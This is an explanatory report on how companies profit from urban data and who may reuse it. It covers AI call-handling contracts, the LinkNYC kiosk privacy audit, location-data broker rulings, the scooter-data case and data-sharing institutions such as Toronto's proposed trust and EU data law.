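Companies make money from urban data mainly by selling services to the city, training software that they can sell elsewhere, selling advertising, or selling the data itself. A contractor's contract with the city mostly determines whether it can turn residents' calls into its own product.

### Selling services to the city

San Diego police use software from Invictus. Its AI agent answers and sorts non-emergency calls, and other features transcribe 911 calls and prompt dispatchers to ask certain questions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the city paid $263,434 for a year from July 2025, and renewing would cost about $600,000 a year. The city waived competitive bidding. Axon, which already supplied the police's body cameras, bought Invictus in 2025.

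Buena Park, also in California, started with much less: a one-year, $25,000 pilot with the company Aurelian, according to Voice of OC's *Buena Park Eyes AI Assisted Police Calls* (2026). One assistant will answer the non-emergency line, and another will show 911 dispatchers any questions they have missed. A police captain told the council that dispatchers would handle 70% fewer non-emergency calls. SNO911 (2026), an emergency call agency in Washington State, cites a centre in that state where Aurelian's software automates 75–80% of such calls. Both figures come from agencies arguing for buying the software, and they don't show how many callers got the help they wanted.

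A small police contract can be worth more to a supplier than its price if the police later buy the supplier's other products. Flock already supplied licence-plate readers to the police in Berkeley, and three proposed purchases would have added fixed cameras, community video feeds and drones. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) warned that this would put all of the police's active surveillance on one company's platform. The city would then find it hard to leave if the company raised its prices or changed its terms.

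### Kiosks paid for by advertising

In 2014 New York let a consortium called CityBridge install kiosks, known as LinkNYC, on its pavements. Each kiosk offers free Wi-Fi, phone calls and charging, and has two 55-inch screens for advertisements and public announcements. According to the New York City Comptroller, the kiosks cost taxpayers nothing to build, and the city expected more than $500 million from the advertising over 12 years. The consortium included Sidewalk Labs, the Alphabet company that later planned a new district in Toronto.

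*Testimony of Daniel Schwarz* (Schwarz, 2023), a statement for the New York Civil Liberties Union, reports that, according to the city, the advertising model failed and LinkNYC faced bankruptcy. A revised agreement in 2021 cut the city's share of revenue from 50% to 8%. Meanwhile, Intersection, a company involved in the project, was telling Los Angeles that LinkNYC had brought in $69 million in 2019. Both accounts could be true, since a business can have high revenue and still lose money, but New Yorkers had little way to check.

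Intersection promised advertisers "hypertargeting in the physical world". It described using data from phones on the Wi-Fi, beacons that detect apps, and outside sources to work out what kinds of people were near a kiosk. A phone can reveal an identifier when it searches for a network, even if its owner never connects. Schwarz acknowledges it was unclear how Intersection put this into practice, and a sales pitch is weak evidence of what the kiosks collected.

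The audit gives firmer evidence. The consultancy KPMG checked the project's privacy practices in the second half of 2021, and CityBridge's *Compliance with Franchise Agreement Privacy Policy Provisions* (2022) quotes its four findings:

- CityBridge did not anonymise the MAC addresses of users' devices (the identifiers that devices use on a network), although its privacy policy and its agreement with the city required this.
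- People using LinkNYC saw Intersection's privacy policy instead of LinkNYC's.
- Some welcome emails lacked the required option to unsubscribe.
- The page that people saw when they connected lacked required information.

CityBridge replied that it had fixed all four and now hashed the MAC addresses, converting each one into a code. But if the same address always produces the same code, CityBridge can still recognise a returning phone, and the data is pseudonymised rather than anonymised. The company did not say whether the codes change.

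The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Cover Letter to Release of Privacy Audit* is more favourable to CityBridge. It concludes that the company had largely complied, and reports no evidence that it shared personal information beyond what the agreement allowed. However, the audit did not focus on how much data CityBridge collected, and neither KPMG nor the city verified the repairs. The city received the final report in March 2022 but did not publish it until January 2023, with parts redacted. In June 2023 Schwarz was still asking for a list of the roughly 30 sensors in each kiosk.

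### Training on a city's data

Antwerp's contractor trained a noise-recognition model on recordings of the city's streets, and the regulator's deletion order did not cover the model. American contracts often show whether a vendor is allowed to do something similar, but they don't show whether it has done so.

In 2024 the City of Everett (2024), in Washington State, signed a one-year, $225,000 contract with Flock. The contract permanently allows Flock to anonymise the city's data, train machine-learning algorithms on the anonymised data, and use and distribute that data to improve its products. Flock may not sell the anonymised data, but it can sell software trained on it.

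A city would struggle to check that the data is anonymous. Cutting a caller's name from a recording leaves the voice, and deleting a plate number from a picture may leave a van that people can recognise by its unusual colour.

Dunwoody, a city near Atlanta, got stricter terms. In February 2026 its council was about to buy Flock's software for 911 dispatchers when members noticed that Flock had removed a promise not to sell customers' data from its online terms. Flock said the sentence was redundant because the company "cannot and does not sell Customer Data". Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody City Council votes to defer Flock contract over data use concerns* (2026) reports that the mayor, Lynn Deutsch, was more troubled that a company could change the terms nine months into a one-year subscription.

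Residents then learned that Flock employees had opened feeds from cameras in a Jewish community centre's pool, gym and gymnastics room. Deutsch found they had done this for a possible sales call with another police agency. Flock replied that Dunwoody was in a programme in which cities authorise selected employees to demonstrate products. According to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody approves Flock contract after delays over security and privacy concerns* (2026), the company apologised to the centre and agreed to stop using Dunwoody for demonstrations.

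The council approved the $15,000 software contract in April, after two months of negotiation. Axios' *After delays and security concerns, Dunwoody approves Flock agreement* (2026) reports that the council also agreed to spend $200,000 on Flock's drones.

The new agreement, Flock's *Master Services Agreement*, makes the city the sole owner of its data. Flock may use the data to run and improve its services, but may not train AI models on it, even in de-identified form, unless the city manager agrees in writing. It may not sell the data, or use it for advertising without written consent. Changes to Flock's online terms do not bind the city unless both sides sign them. The city may audit Flock's compliance.

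The ban on training may have a gap. If the city orders a service it was not using when the agreement took effect, the order counts as consent to "the foregoing use" of its data for that service. It is unclear whether that use includes training. If it does, ordering the 911 software might have given Flock permission to train on that data.

Flock also owns the "outputs, analyses, reports, models, or other results" that its services generate. An AI summary of a 911 call could well be an output, in which case Flock would own the summary even though the city would own the call. When the agreement ends, Flock must let the city download its data, then delete that data and certify the deletion in writing. That duty does not cover Flock's own property.

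### When the vendor hears the call

A company that transcribes calls can receive the caller's voice, address and request together, so its terms matter more than most. Axon's *Standard Terms and Conditions for the Prepared™ Communications Service* covers software that transcribes, translates and analyses emergency calls. inewsource (2026) reports that Chula Vista, near San Diego, voted to buy the product in March 2026. The standard terms are best read as Axon's opening offer, since a city can negotiate different ones.

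Under those terms, Axon and its licensors own whatever callers or their phones transmit to Axon, including audio, video and location, along with any transcript or translation. The city gets only a licence to use it. The definition of caller data clearly covers a video that a caller sends through Axon's link. It is less clear whether it covers an ordinary voice call, which reaches the call centre first, although the terms also describe transcription as a way of processing caller data.

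Axon treats data from the city differently. It receives a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use this data to develop its products, and the clause does not require it to remove identifying details first. The data includes callers' phone numbers that dispatchers enter, and conversations between dispatchers and emergency crews that reach Axon.

| | Everett and Flock, 2024 | Dunwoody and Flock, 2026 | Axon's standard terms |
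|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the data? | The city keeps its rights in material it produces | The city, but Flock owns outputs | Axon owns what callers send it |
| May the vendor use it to develop AI? | Yes, if anonymised | Only with written consent, which a new order may imply | The licence for data from the city covers product development |
| For how long? | Forever | As far as the consent allows | Forever |
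| What happens at the end? | Flock keeps its right to anonymised data | Flock deletes the city's data and certifies it | Axon cuts off access, but the city may keep using its copies |

A city on Axon's standard terms should save any recordings it needs before the contract ends, because Axon has no duty to store them afterwards.

San Diego's contract with Invictus is narrower. It bars the company from collecting or using callers' data "except as necessary to provide the contracted services". How well this protects callers depends on those services, which include "AI insights". Reem Suleiman of Fight for the Future, a campaign group, told Axios that the term is broad enough to allow voice recognition later. The police say it means documenting calls and suggesting questions. A list of forbidden uses in the contract would settle the matter more easily than an argument over what "insights" means.

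In Buena Park, the police captain assured the council that Aurelian would retain no data and that the contract would forbid sharing. The captain also said the system would record and store calls for dispatchers to review. Both statements could be true if the police, rather than Aurelian, hold the recordings, but the council would need to know who runs the storage.

Owning data does not give a city much control if the city also grants others broad rights to use it. Under another Everett contract, with the AI supplier Govstream, the city keeps all rights in its data but gives the company an irrevocable licence, which Govstream can pass on through several layers of sublicensing. Supplemental AI terms set strict data protection requirements and may limit this licence.

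Short retention periods have a similar weakness, because a company can train a model on the data before deleting it. In a contract for police footage, the City of Indianapolis requires its contractor to delete recordings after 30 days unless an order form says otherwise. That greatly reduces what a thief could steal or an officer could search, but 30 days is long enough to train a model, so a city that wants to prevent training has to forbid it separately.

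### The trade in phone locations

A data broker can collect location data without a contract with the city, for example by paying the maker of a weather app to include the broker's software, which then reports the phone's location. Each report usually carries an advertising identifier, a code that stays with the phone, so the broker can join the reports into a mobility trace. Customers include advertisers, investors, researchers and government agencies.

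Kochava, an Idaho data broker, sold location data from hundreds of millions of devices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued it in 2022. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026), the FTC alleged that Kochava had also collected names, home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers, linked them to precise locations, and sold services that could identify people. If so, customers could have identified people without the matching techniques that researchers use to re-identify location traces.

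The FTC relied on its power to stop unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. According to a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Kochava case established that likely harm is enough and that selling data on visits to sensitive places can meet this standard.

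On 4 May 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement that would bar the data broker Kochava from selling data associated with sensitive locations unless the person has clearly agreed (White & Case, *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*). The settlement still needed a judge's approval. Kochava told AdExchanger that the settlement reflected the company's commitment to privacy (*The FTC Bars Kochava From Selling Sensitive Data Without Consent*).

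The commentary objects that the order defines sensitive locations too narrowly and does not ban the use of sensitive data. Even if a broker removes every clinic visit, the rest of a person's location trace can still identify them. The FTC has sometimes gone further. In 2024 it barred another company, InMarket, from selling precise location data at all, according to Captain Compliance's *FTC Bans Data Broker Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data*. But each order binds only the company the FTC pursued.

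### State bans on selling precise locations

State laws can cover a whole market. By July 2026, three states (Maryland, Oregon and Virginia) had banned the sale of precise location data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Joins Oregon, Maryland With Geolocation Data Sale Ban* (2026) and Proskauer's *Oregon Strengthens Geolocation Data Privacy and Children's Personal Data Protections*. TechFeed's *Virginia Bans Sale of Geolocation Data* gives the definitions of a sale.

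| State | Ban in force from | What counts as a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 2025 | An exchange for money or anything else of value |
| Oregon | 1 January 2026 | An exchange for money or anything else of value |
| Virginia | 1 July 2026 | An exchange for money |

An app maker that gives a broker its users' locations in return for free software might break the law in Oregon but not in Virginia. Virginia previously allowed companies to handle precise locations with consent. A flat ban is simpler for residents because they no longer have to judge each request.

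Oregon and Virginia treat a location as precise if it places someone within a radius of 1,750 feet, or about 530 metres. The Record's *Virginia enacts ban on precise geolocation data sales* describes this as enough to stop brokers from pinpointing where people live, work and worship, which is right for a single location but less so for a trace, a series of locations over time. A circle of that size covers about a third of a square mile, which is smaller than the area given by many of the phone records in *Carpenter*. Brokers can therefore still sell traces as coarse as those records, and such traces are detailed enough to single people out.

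The bans apply to selling location data, so a company can still use locations it collects itself to sell advertisements. The advertising industry and others have warned that such laws could affect digital services (Mackie, 2026). A map or delivery app can still use a customer's location to provide its service, but a free app funded by selling locations will have to find other income.

According to Consumer Reports' *Virginia’s new law will ban the sale of precise consumer location data*, California, Connecticut, Massachusetts and Vermont were considering similar bans in 2026.

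### When the city demands data from companies

Sometimes a company has data that the city wants. Rental scooters appeared on Californian pavements in late 2017, and residents soon complained that they were in the way. In 2018 Los Angeles began requiring scooter companies to share their vehicles' locations in return for a permit.

Companies supply this data through the Mobility Data Specification, a standard format that lets a city read every operator's records the same way. It covers where and when each ride starts and ends, and its route, according to Midpage's *Justin Sanchez v. LADOT*. It does not include the rider's name.

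A city can use the data to find scooters blocking a pavement, check whether a company has exceeded its permit, or decide where to build a cycle lane. GMSR's *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* describes how the Open Mobility Foundation, whose members include cities and scooter companies, argued this in court. Without the data, the city would have to rely on companies to report whether they were following its rules.

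Justin Sanchez, who often rode scooters, sued Los Angeles with help from the American Civil Liberties Union. He argued that collecting scooter location data was an unreasonable search because the city could keep it and later link a ride to a person or a sensitive place. A judge dismissed the case in February 2021, calling the city's interests "legitimate and substantial" (Carey, 2021, *US court dismisses lawsuit against LA's mobility data sharing requirement*). The judge found that riders had no reasonable expectation of privacy in anonymous location data. Seven technologists and urban planning experts told the appeals court that the judge was wrong because the data was not anonymous (Albert, 2021, *Clinic Files Technologists' Brief in Ninth Circuit Scooter Privacy Case*).

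The experts had a strong point, since a ride that begins at someone's front door can identify the rider without a name. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, upheld the dismissal in May 2022. The opinion in *Sanchez v. LADOT* (Hurwitz, 2022) rests on two main arguments. The first is that riders knowingly give their location to the scooter company, so the third-party doctrine applies. The second is that the data tracks a scooter rented by a series of different people, while the data in *Carpenter* tracked one person over several days.

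### Whether *Sanchez* survives

*Chatrie*, the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on Google's location records, weakens the argument that scooter riders chose to share their location, because the Court refused to treat turning on a phone feature as giving up privacy. One scooter ride can also reveal the kind of private visit that concerned the majority. Like the scooter data, the locations police first received had no names attached, so a city can't rely on the absence of names as confidently as before.

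The argument about the scooter is stronger. A scooter company has to know where its property is, and renters expect this. Los Angeles also received records of separate rides, rather than a continuous record of one person's phone like Google's.

A court could therefore keep the result in *Sanchez* even if it had to rewrite much of the reasoning. For now the ruling remains binding in the Ninth Circuit, where a panel of judges can normally abandon an earlier ruling only if it is clearly irreconcilable with a later Supreme Court decision. A city that kept years of exact routes, or let police search them for one person, would have a much weaker legal case than one that used the data to clear pavements.

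Cities can reduce the legal risk by asking for less data. To clear a pavement, a city needs the current position of a parked scooter, but not the route of its last ride. To plan a cycle lane, it needs information about routes, but a monthly total for each street would usually be enough. The city doesn't need to keep the exact start and end of every ride for years for either task.

### Investment, secrets and better services

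Companies argue that they should profit from data because they paid to collect it. LinkNYC gave New York a network that taxpayers did not have to build, and Flock's agreement with Dunwoody records that the company developed its products entirely at its own expense. This is a good reason for a company to own its software and charge for it, but a weaker reason to own the calls, because residents supply those and taxpayers fund the phone line. A city that receives free equipment may also give up pavement space, residents' data or a share of the revenue in return.

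Companies also argue that openness would help competitors. A list of every scooter ride shows where demand is highest, and a rival could try to get it from the city through a public records request. American law gives companies some protection. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that Los Angeles could not make hotels show police their guest lists without first giving the hotels a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. But a company can keep its pricing and code secret while disclosing which sensors it has installed and how long it keeps the data. If even those disclosures are commercially sensitive, the city can appoint an independent auditor, as long as the auditor is allowed to examine what the company actually collects.

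The best argument for letting vendors reuse data is that it could improve the service. At the Buena Park hearing, council member Susan Sonne pointed out that the demonstration calls had no sobbing, background noise or irrelevant detail. Software trained only on such calls will probably do worse with real ones, and callers with less common accents may suffer most. Aurelian's system is supposed to transfer any call it can't interpret to a dispatcher, but that helps only if the system detects its error.

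A city can support that kind of improvement without granting a perpetual licence. It could let a vendor train on a fixed set of calls for a stated purpose, with callers' consent where possible, and require the vendor to report whether errors fell for each language. If the vendor sells the resulting model elsewhere, the city could also ask for a lower price, since its residents helped make the product.

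## Who may reuse urban data for public benefit, and through what institutions?

Hamburg has paid people to count traffic by hand to check whether a temporary bike lane was working. According to a report by The New Institute, a Hamburg think tank, the city's planners lack representative data on which streets cyclists use, how fast they ride, and where they start and finish. Companies that rent out scooters or sell tracking devices for bikes record many such journeys, but each has data only on its own customers. Firms such as TomTom already combine data on car traffic, so planners can see drivers' needs much more easily than cyclists'.

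Closed data also makes research hard to check. D'Silva and colleagues tried to reproduce the attack that rebuilds people's movements from phone totals, but they had neither the original data nor the code, and their version did much worse. A city that knew only the original results could have decided its totals were too dangerous to publish.

Some residents also get worse service because speech software makes more mistakes with accents and languages that were rare in its training data. A caller whose words are misrecognized may give up on the city's phone line. Developers can fix this only if someone collects recordings of these speakers and lets others use them.

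### Collecting voices by district

Project Vaani is an open collection of Indian speech created by a team from the Indian Institute of Science, the technology park ARTPARK and Google DeepMind. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 31,255 hours of speech in 105 languages, from 158,441 people in 165 of India's roughly 800 districts. No other open collection of Indian speech covers more than 23 languages. India's 2011 census grouped the mother tongues with more than 10,000 speakers into 121 languages.

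Vaani organized its speech collection by place, whereas most collections start with a list of languages. In each district, local coordinators recruited at least 800 people aged 20 to 70, with equal numbers of men and women. The speakers looked at pictures on a phone and said whatever came to mind, in the language they use at home. Pictures work for people who can't read and for languages with no script.

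People from the same district as the speakers transcribed about 7% of the speech in Vaani. The rest is still useful because a model can learn the sounds of a language without text. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), a speech recognition model for Indian languages, was first trained on 29,912 hours of untranscribed Vaani recordings.

Pulikodan and colleagues trained nine copies of a small speech recogniser, each on Hindi from a different state, to see whether location matters within a language. They then tested each copy on speech from all nine states. The copies tended to do better on speech from states near their training state than on speech from distant ones. The researchers could not have seen this difference if the recordings had been labelled only "Hindi".

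Location labels let a buyer check where speech recognition software fails. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026) tests speech recognisers on Hindi from 1,062 speakers in 102 districts. The widely used Whisper-large-v3 had error rates between 26.4% and 32.8% on the benchmark's three measures, while a better open model had error rates between 13.1% and 20.0%. A city could run a test like this before buying a speech recogniser for its phone line.

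### What protects Vaani's speakers

Every speaker needs a consent form on file, and the published data uses codes instead of names. Reviewers also look for personal information, but their instructions give examples such as bank details and identity card numbers, so a remark about where someone works might get through. They listened to the recordings that software had flagged and to only about a tenth of the others.

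The published labels omit names but still reveal a lot about each speaker: their gender, languages, postcode, and the places they have lived, with the number of years in each. Age isn't listed, but anyone can estimate it by adding up those years.

The voices are also undisguised, and the project requires each speaker to provide usable recordings for at least 40 pictures. In the Rutland experiment, even disguised voices were easy to single out when the attacker had thirty recordings of each person. Someone who already has a recording of a Vaani speaker could therefore probably find that person's clips. Pulikodan and colleagues acknowledge that people could also use the recordings to clone voices.

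Vaani's speakers knew they were contributing to a speech collection, and they talked about pictures rather than their own lives. Someone who calls a city service has not agreed to anything similar, so a city that wants better speech software should start with volunteers. Recordings made under Vaani's rules would still be an imperfect substitute for real calls, because the rules exclude background noise such as televisions and crying children, which software on a phone line has to handle.

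Vaani could probably publish less about each speaker and remain useful. The Hindi experiment shows that the speaker's state matters, but it doesn't show that developers need a postcode or a list of former homes. The project could publish each speaker's district openly and give the finer details only to researchers who sign an agreement, though this would add some delay and paperwork. At present anyone may use the collection, including Google's competitors and small research groups that would struggle to negotiate access.

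### Five ways to decide who gets access

Somebody has to approve signed agreements and act if a researcher breaks the terms. Cities and governments have tried or proposed at least five arrangements for doing this.

| Arrangement | Who decides? | Who may apply? | What do they get? | Who can be held to account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open data portal | The department that publishes | Nobody needs to | Whatever the department considers safe for everyone | The department, but rarely the users |
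| State-led sharing, as in Singapore | Ministers and public agencies | Mainly other agencies | Records about named people, if a task needs them | Officials under criminal law, and ministers in parliament |
| Data trust, as proposed in Toronto | An independent board | Any organisation that wants to collect or use the data | Data without identifying details, or more with approval | The board, and users through their agreements |
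| Negotiated challenge, as in Hamburg | Companies decide what to share, and a jury helps choose the user | Teams that enter a competition | Selected data for one study | The winning team, under its contracts |
| Residents' control, as in Barcelona | Each resident | Anyone the resident might choose | Whatever the resident allows | Each recipient, if the resident notices misuse |

Open data is the easiest of these to use. A student can download New York's noise complaints immediately without explaining why, and so can a journalist who suspects that the city neglects certain districts. Officials cannot refuse access because they find a question awkward. Open access works well for timetables, maps and counts of busy places.

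Open publication works badly for detailed records about people, because a city can't take back what it has published. Citi Bike's current files leave out riders' gender and birth year, but anyone who downloaded the old files can keep those details. Cities therefore need to decide carefully before releasing such data. Vienna tries to assign responsibility for that decision by classifying its data and recording which part of the administration is in charge of it, according to the OECD.

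Other useful data stays in the department that collected it. The OECD reports that Japanese ministries and local governments produce large amounts of data but mostly keep and analyse it separately. Singapore addressed this problem with its 2018 Public Sector (Governance) Act, which lets ministers direct public agencies to share data with one another. Under the Act, officials who disclose data without permission, or re-identify people in anonymised data, can face up to two years in prison.

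Singapore's approach allows quick access to data and imposes real penalties on individual officials, but it gives residents little say. The country's main data protection law doesn't apply to public agencies, and the government can change how it uses the data. During the pandemic, ministers said that TraceTogether, the national contact-tracing system, would be used only for tracing. In January 2021 the government disclosed that police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. After public criticism, parliament limited police access to seven categories of serious crime, but most residents had already joined the system by then.

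### Toronto's Urban Data Trust

In a data trust, an independent body, rather than the government or the companies that collect the data, decides who may use a pool of data and on what terms. The best-known proposal came from Sidewalk Labs, the Alphabet company that was also involved in New York's Wi-Fi kiosks. In 2017 it won a competition to plan Quayside, a 12-acre site on Toronto's waterfront, for the public development agency Waterfront Toronto.

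Sidewalk Labs' plan relied on sensors in streets and buildings, and people soon asked who would own the data. In October 2018 the company gave up any claim to own it and proposed a trust. Its 2019 master plan defined "urban data" as personal and non-personal information collected in the physical environment, including streets, parks, buildings open to the public and some private buildings. The definition excluded "transaction data", which people provide directly when they use, for example, an app or a website.

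Any organisation wanting to collect or use urban data, including Sidewalk Labs, would have had to apply to the trust and explain the purpose, benefits and risks. Data without identifying details would normally have become public. A company that wanted to keep the data to itself, or to use information that identified people, would have faced closer scrutiny.

Critics raised several objections:

- **Identifying details.** Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner, resigned as an adviser in October 2018 because other companies would not have had to remove identifying details at the point of collection. Sidewalk Labs replied that it would do so itself, but that the trust should decide what to require of others.
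- **Authority.** Ontario's privacy commissioner at the time, Brian Beamish, warned that the trust would lack independent public oversight and would overlap with existing privacy bodies. The company had presented it as an extra layer on top of the law.
- **The definition.** "Urban data" has no meaning in Canadian privacy law. The line between it and transaction data was also hard to defend, since a phone app can follow someone down a street as well as a camera can.
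- **Public release.** Other people could link data without names to further records and identify residents. Large companies would also be in the best position to profit from the data.
- **Influence.** Bianca Wylie, an open-government advocate, objected to the whole model because it let a company shape public space and the way a city governs itself. No change to the trust's rules could have answered that.

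In late 2019 Sidewalk Labs dropped both the trust and the term "urban data", and agreed that Waterfront Toronto would lead on data governance. This answered the complaint that a company was designing its own regulator. But Waterfront Toronto was a public agency that hoped to develop the site, so its oversight of the data would have been less independent than the trust was meant to be.

By February 2020 Waterfront Toronto had endorsed 144 of Sidewalk Labs' 160 proposed innovations, but its advisory panel still wanted to know what benefits would justify collecting the data. Sidewalk Labs cancelled the project on 7 May 2020 and blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. The privacy dispute had delayed the project and reduced public support, but nobody outside the company can say how much that contributed to the decision. The project shows a good deal about how public confidence can be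 lost, but it offers little evidence on whether a data trust can work, because the trust never considered an application.

### Two companies out of thirteen

The city of Hamburg and The New Institute ran a competition to find out how a new bike lane on the Reeperbahn, a busy street in the St. Pauli district, had changed how people travelled. Companies were meant to lend data to the winning team for a single study.

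The organisers invited 13 companies and other organisations to contribute, and two agreed. The others said they lacked staff or interest, were already involved in similar projects, or had had bad experiences with cities. The two that joined hoped better evidence would lead to better cycling infrastructure, which would help their business.

IoT Venture, which makes tracking devices for bikes, offered routes with times, speeds and coordinates. The scooter company Bolt offered the starting points, destinations, routes and speeds of rental trips. Both datasets covered three periods within two years, so the winner could compare traffic before and after the lane opened in November 2022.

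Getting that far took about a year and a half. The city and The New Institute agreed on the project in late 2021. They then held workshops for months to find a suitable question, because the city had no list of problems that private data could solve. The tender came out in February 2023, and the finalists presented their ideas in May.

The legal work was harder. The original plan was to send the data through the city's data platform, with the city, the companies and the winner sharing legal responsibility. Then France's data protection regulator fined another scooter company, Cityscoot, €125,000 over how often and how precisely it recorded locations. Hamburg's regulator raised similar concerns about Bolt's data and recommended that Bolt anonymise it before sharing.

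Hamburg did not want to become a controller of the companies' data, so it kept the data off its platform. But telling the companies to anonymise their records might also have made the city a controller, because it would have been deciding what happened to the records. The city therefore stopped helping the companies altogether, and they sent their data directly to the winner. Lawyers from two city departments, an outside law firm and a legal researcher worked on the arrangement.

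Bolt moved the start and end of each trip by a random distance and gave each rider a new code after a block of several days. The New Institute considers it unlikely that anyone could identify riders from the resulting data. However, one person's trips remained linked within a block, so someone who rode to work every morning would be easier to find than an occasional rider. The level of protection depends on the length of the blocks and how far Bolt moved the points.

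The University of Bremen won €40,000 to carry out its proposal, according to The New Institute's *How can we gain insights into cycling and micromobility flows*. It planned an open-source dashboard that would combine statistics, AI and surveys. The New Institute reports that anonymisation did not prevent the analysts from reaching their goals, but this conclusion seems premature because the same report describes the results as still to come.

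The New Institute concludes that voluntary sharing won't happen on a large scale and that cities should make sharing compulsory. Two volunteers out of thirteen is some support for this, but it comes from one city and one kind of data. The think tank also wants a non-profit intermediary to take on the legal responsibility that Hamburg avoided. That would have helped here, but somebody would have to fund the intermediary and pay for its mistakes. *The New Hanse* now uses the past tense for the wider network of cities that the project was meant to start, calling it something The New Institute "aimed to create".

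### Barcelona's test of residents' control

Francesca Bria, who directed the Hamburg project, had earlier led digital policy in Barcelona, where she helped start DECODE. This EU-funded project ran from 2017 to 2019 and tested software in Barcelona and Amsterdam. It aimed to let residents decide who could see their data.

In one Barcelona pilot, residents put sensors in their homes to measure conditions such as noise and air quality. An app let them choose which readings to share, in how much detail and with whom, for example with neighbours but not the public. The software encrypted the readings so that only the chosen group could open them.

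The second pilot let people sign a petition on Decidim, the city's online participation platform, without revealing who they were. It worked in three steps:

1. The city checked that someone was a resident and issued a digital credential to their phone.
2. When the resident signed the petition, the phone produced a mathematical proof that it had a valid credential, without showing whose it was.
3. The proof included a code that was always the same for that person and petition, so the system could reject a second signature.

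Signers could also choose to reveal facts such as their age group or district. The organisers could then see where support came from without holding a list of names.

The pilots were small and did not grow into a citywide service. Zenroom, a program that DECODE's developers wrote to run this kind of cryptography on phones and small devices, is still available as open source. Decidim is also still in use, but it predates DECODE and did not depend on it.

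DECODE showed that the cryptography can work outside a laboratory, but not that most residents want to manage permissions or that enough would share data for the results to be representative. People who volunteer to measure noise, for example, may well live on the noisiest streets. The approach also depends on a device the resident owns, so it can't give passers-by control over a street camera. Once a resident has shared a reading, encryption can't stop the recipient from copying it.

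Residents can have a say in how their data is used without making each decision themselves. The OECD describes how Camden, a London borough, showed people several ways it might use their data and asked how they felt about each. The council used the answers to design an approach that more people would accept. This takes residents less effort than managing an app, but those who disagree with the outcome are bound by it.

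### When EU companies must share

Unlike these arrangements, the EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, lets a city demand records from an unwilling company in cases of "exceptional need". Stefaan Verhulst explains the two kinds of exceptional need in *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?*, from Data Stewards.

The first is a public emergency, such as a flood or an epidemic. A city could ask a phone company where people are gathering, and the company might have to supply personal data in pseudonymised form. The second is a task the law gives the public body, such as producing official statistics. The body can then ask only for non-personal data, and must first show that it cannot get the data any other way, including by buying it at the market price.

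The second kind would probably not have helped Hamburg much. The city would have had to connect its bike-lane study to a specific legal task and show that nobody would sell it suitable data. It could not have obtained individual riders' routes unless they had first been turned into non-personal data.

The Digital Omnibus, the package that would also change the rules on pseudonymised data, could end even this limited duty by restricting compulsory sharing to public emergencies. The European Commission expects this to save businesses €20 million. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the national governments' position, kept the restriction. It would let public bodies demand data to respond to a formally recognised emergency or to help with recovery afterwards. A city that wanted the data to prepare for a future flood would probably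 have to negotiate for it.

Verhulst objects that problems such as poor public transport need a steady supply of data, which an emergency power can't provide. He wants companies and public bodies to appoint data stewards, whose job is to share data responsibly for public benefit. He trains data stewards, so he has an interest in that solution. Hamburg's experience still partly supports him, because several organisations there turned down the invitation for lack of resources.

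### Rules for the organisations in the middle

A European version of Toronto's trust could fall under another EU law, the Data Governance Act of 2022. It covers data intermediaries, which connect people or companies that hold data with those who want to use it. They must notify the authorities and keep the service in a separate legal entity, and they may not use the data for their own purposes. The last rule addresses one of the main worries in Toronto, that the organisation managing access might also profit from the data.

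The Act also lets non-profit bodies register as "data altruism organisations", which collect data that people or companies donate for the public good. A European project like Vaani could collect its data this way. The Act sets conditions for reusing sensitive records that a city already holds. One option is a secure environment where approved researchers analyse the data and take away only the results. This may suit call transcripts better than publishing or withholding them, although the Act doesn't oblige a city to offer it.

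The Digital Omnibus would move these rules and the EU's open data rules into the Data Act. Under the governments' June draft, intermediaries could choose whether to register for an official label, and could run other services within the same company if they kept the operations separate. The governments argue in the draft that the present rules are too strict for intermediaries to fund themselves sustainably. Their draft would also drop plans for a common European consent form for donated data.

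EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposes the package. It argues that most data sharing doesn't go through the Act's mechanisms, and that the Commission has not worked out why. Both sides therefore accept that the Act has achieved little so far but disagree about the remedy. Lighter rules could help a small non-profit get started. But if registration is voluntary, a company can skip it and still call itself neutral, and residents may not know to look for the label.

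EU leaders had asked for the whole package to be agreed by the end of 2026. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments postponed their decision in June after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The governments have since settled their position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that Parliament's two lead committees have drafted their own rules on intermediaries and on oversight of the Data Act. The full Parliament has not yet agreed its position, so the current versions of both laws still apply.

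In the meantime, cities can also get data by making data sharing a condition of operating licences, public contracts and funding agreements, as the New Institute recommends. Los Angeles did much the same with scooter permits. On such terms, Hamburg could have asked each company only for weekly counts by street, with some random noise added. That would have answered much of the question about the Reeperbahn bike lane without the companies sharing records of any rider's trips.
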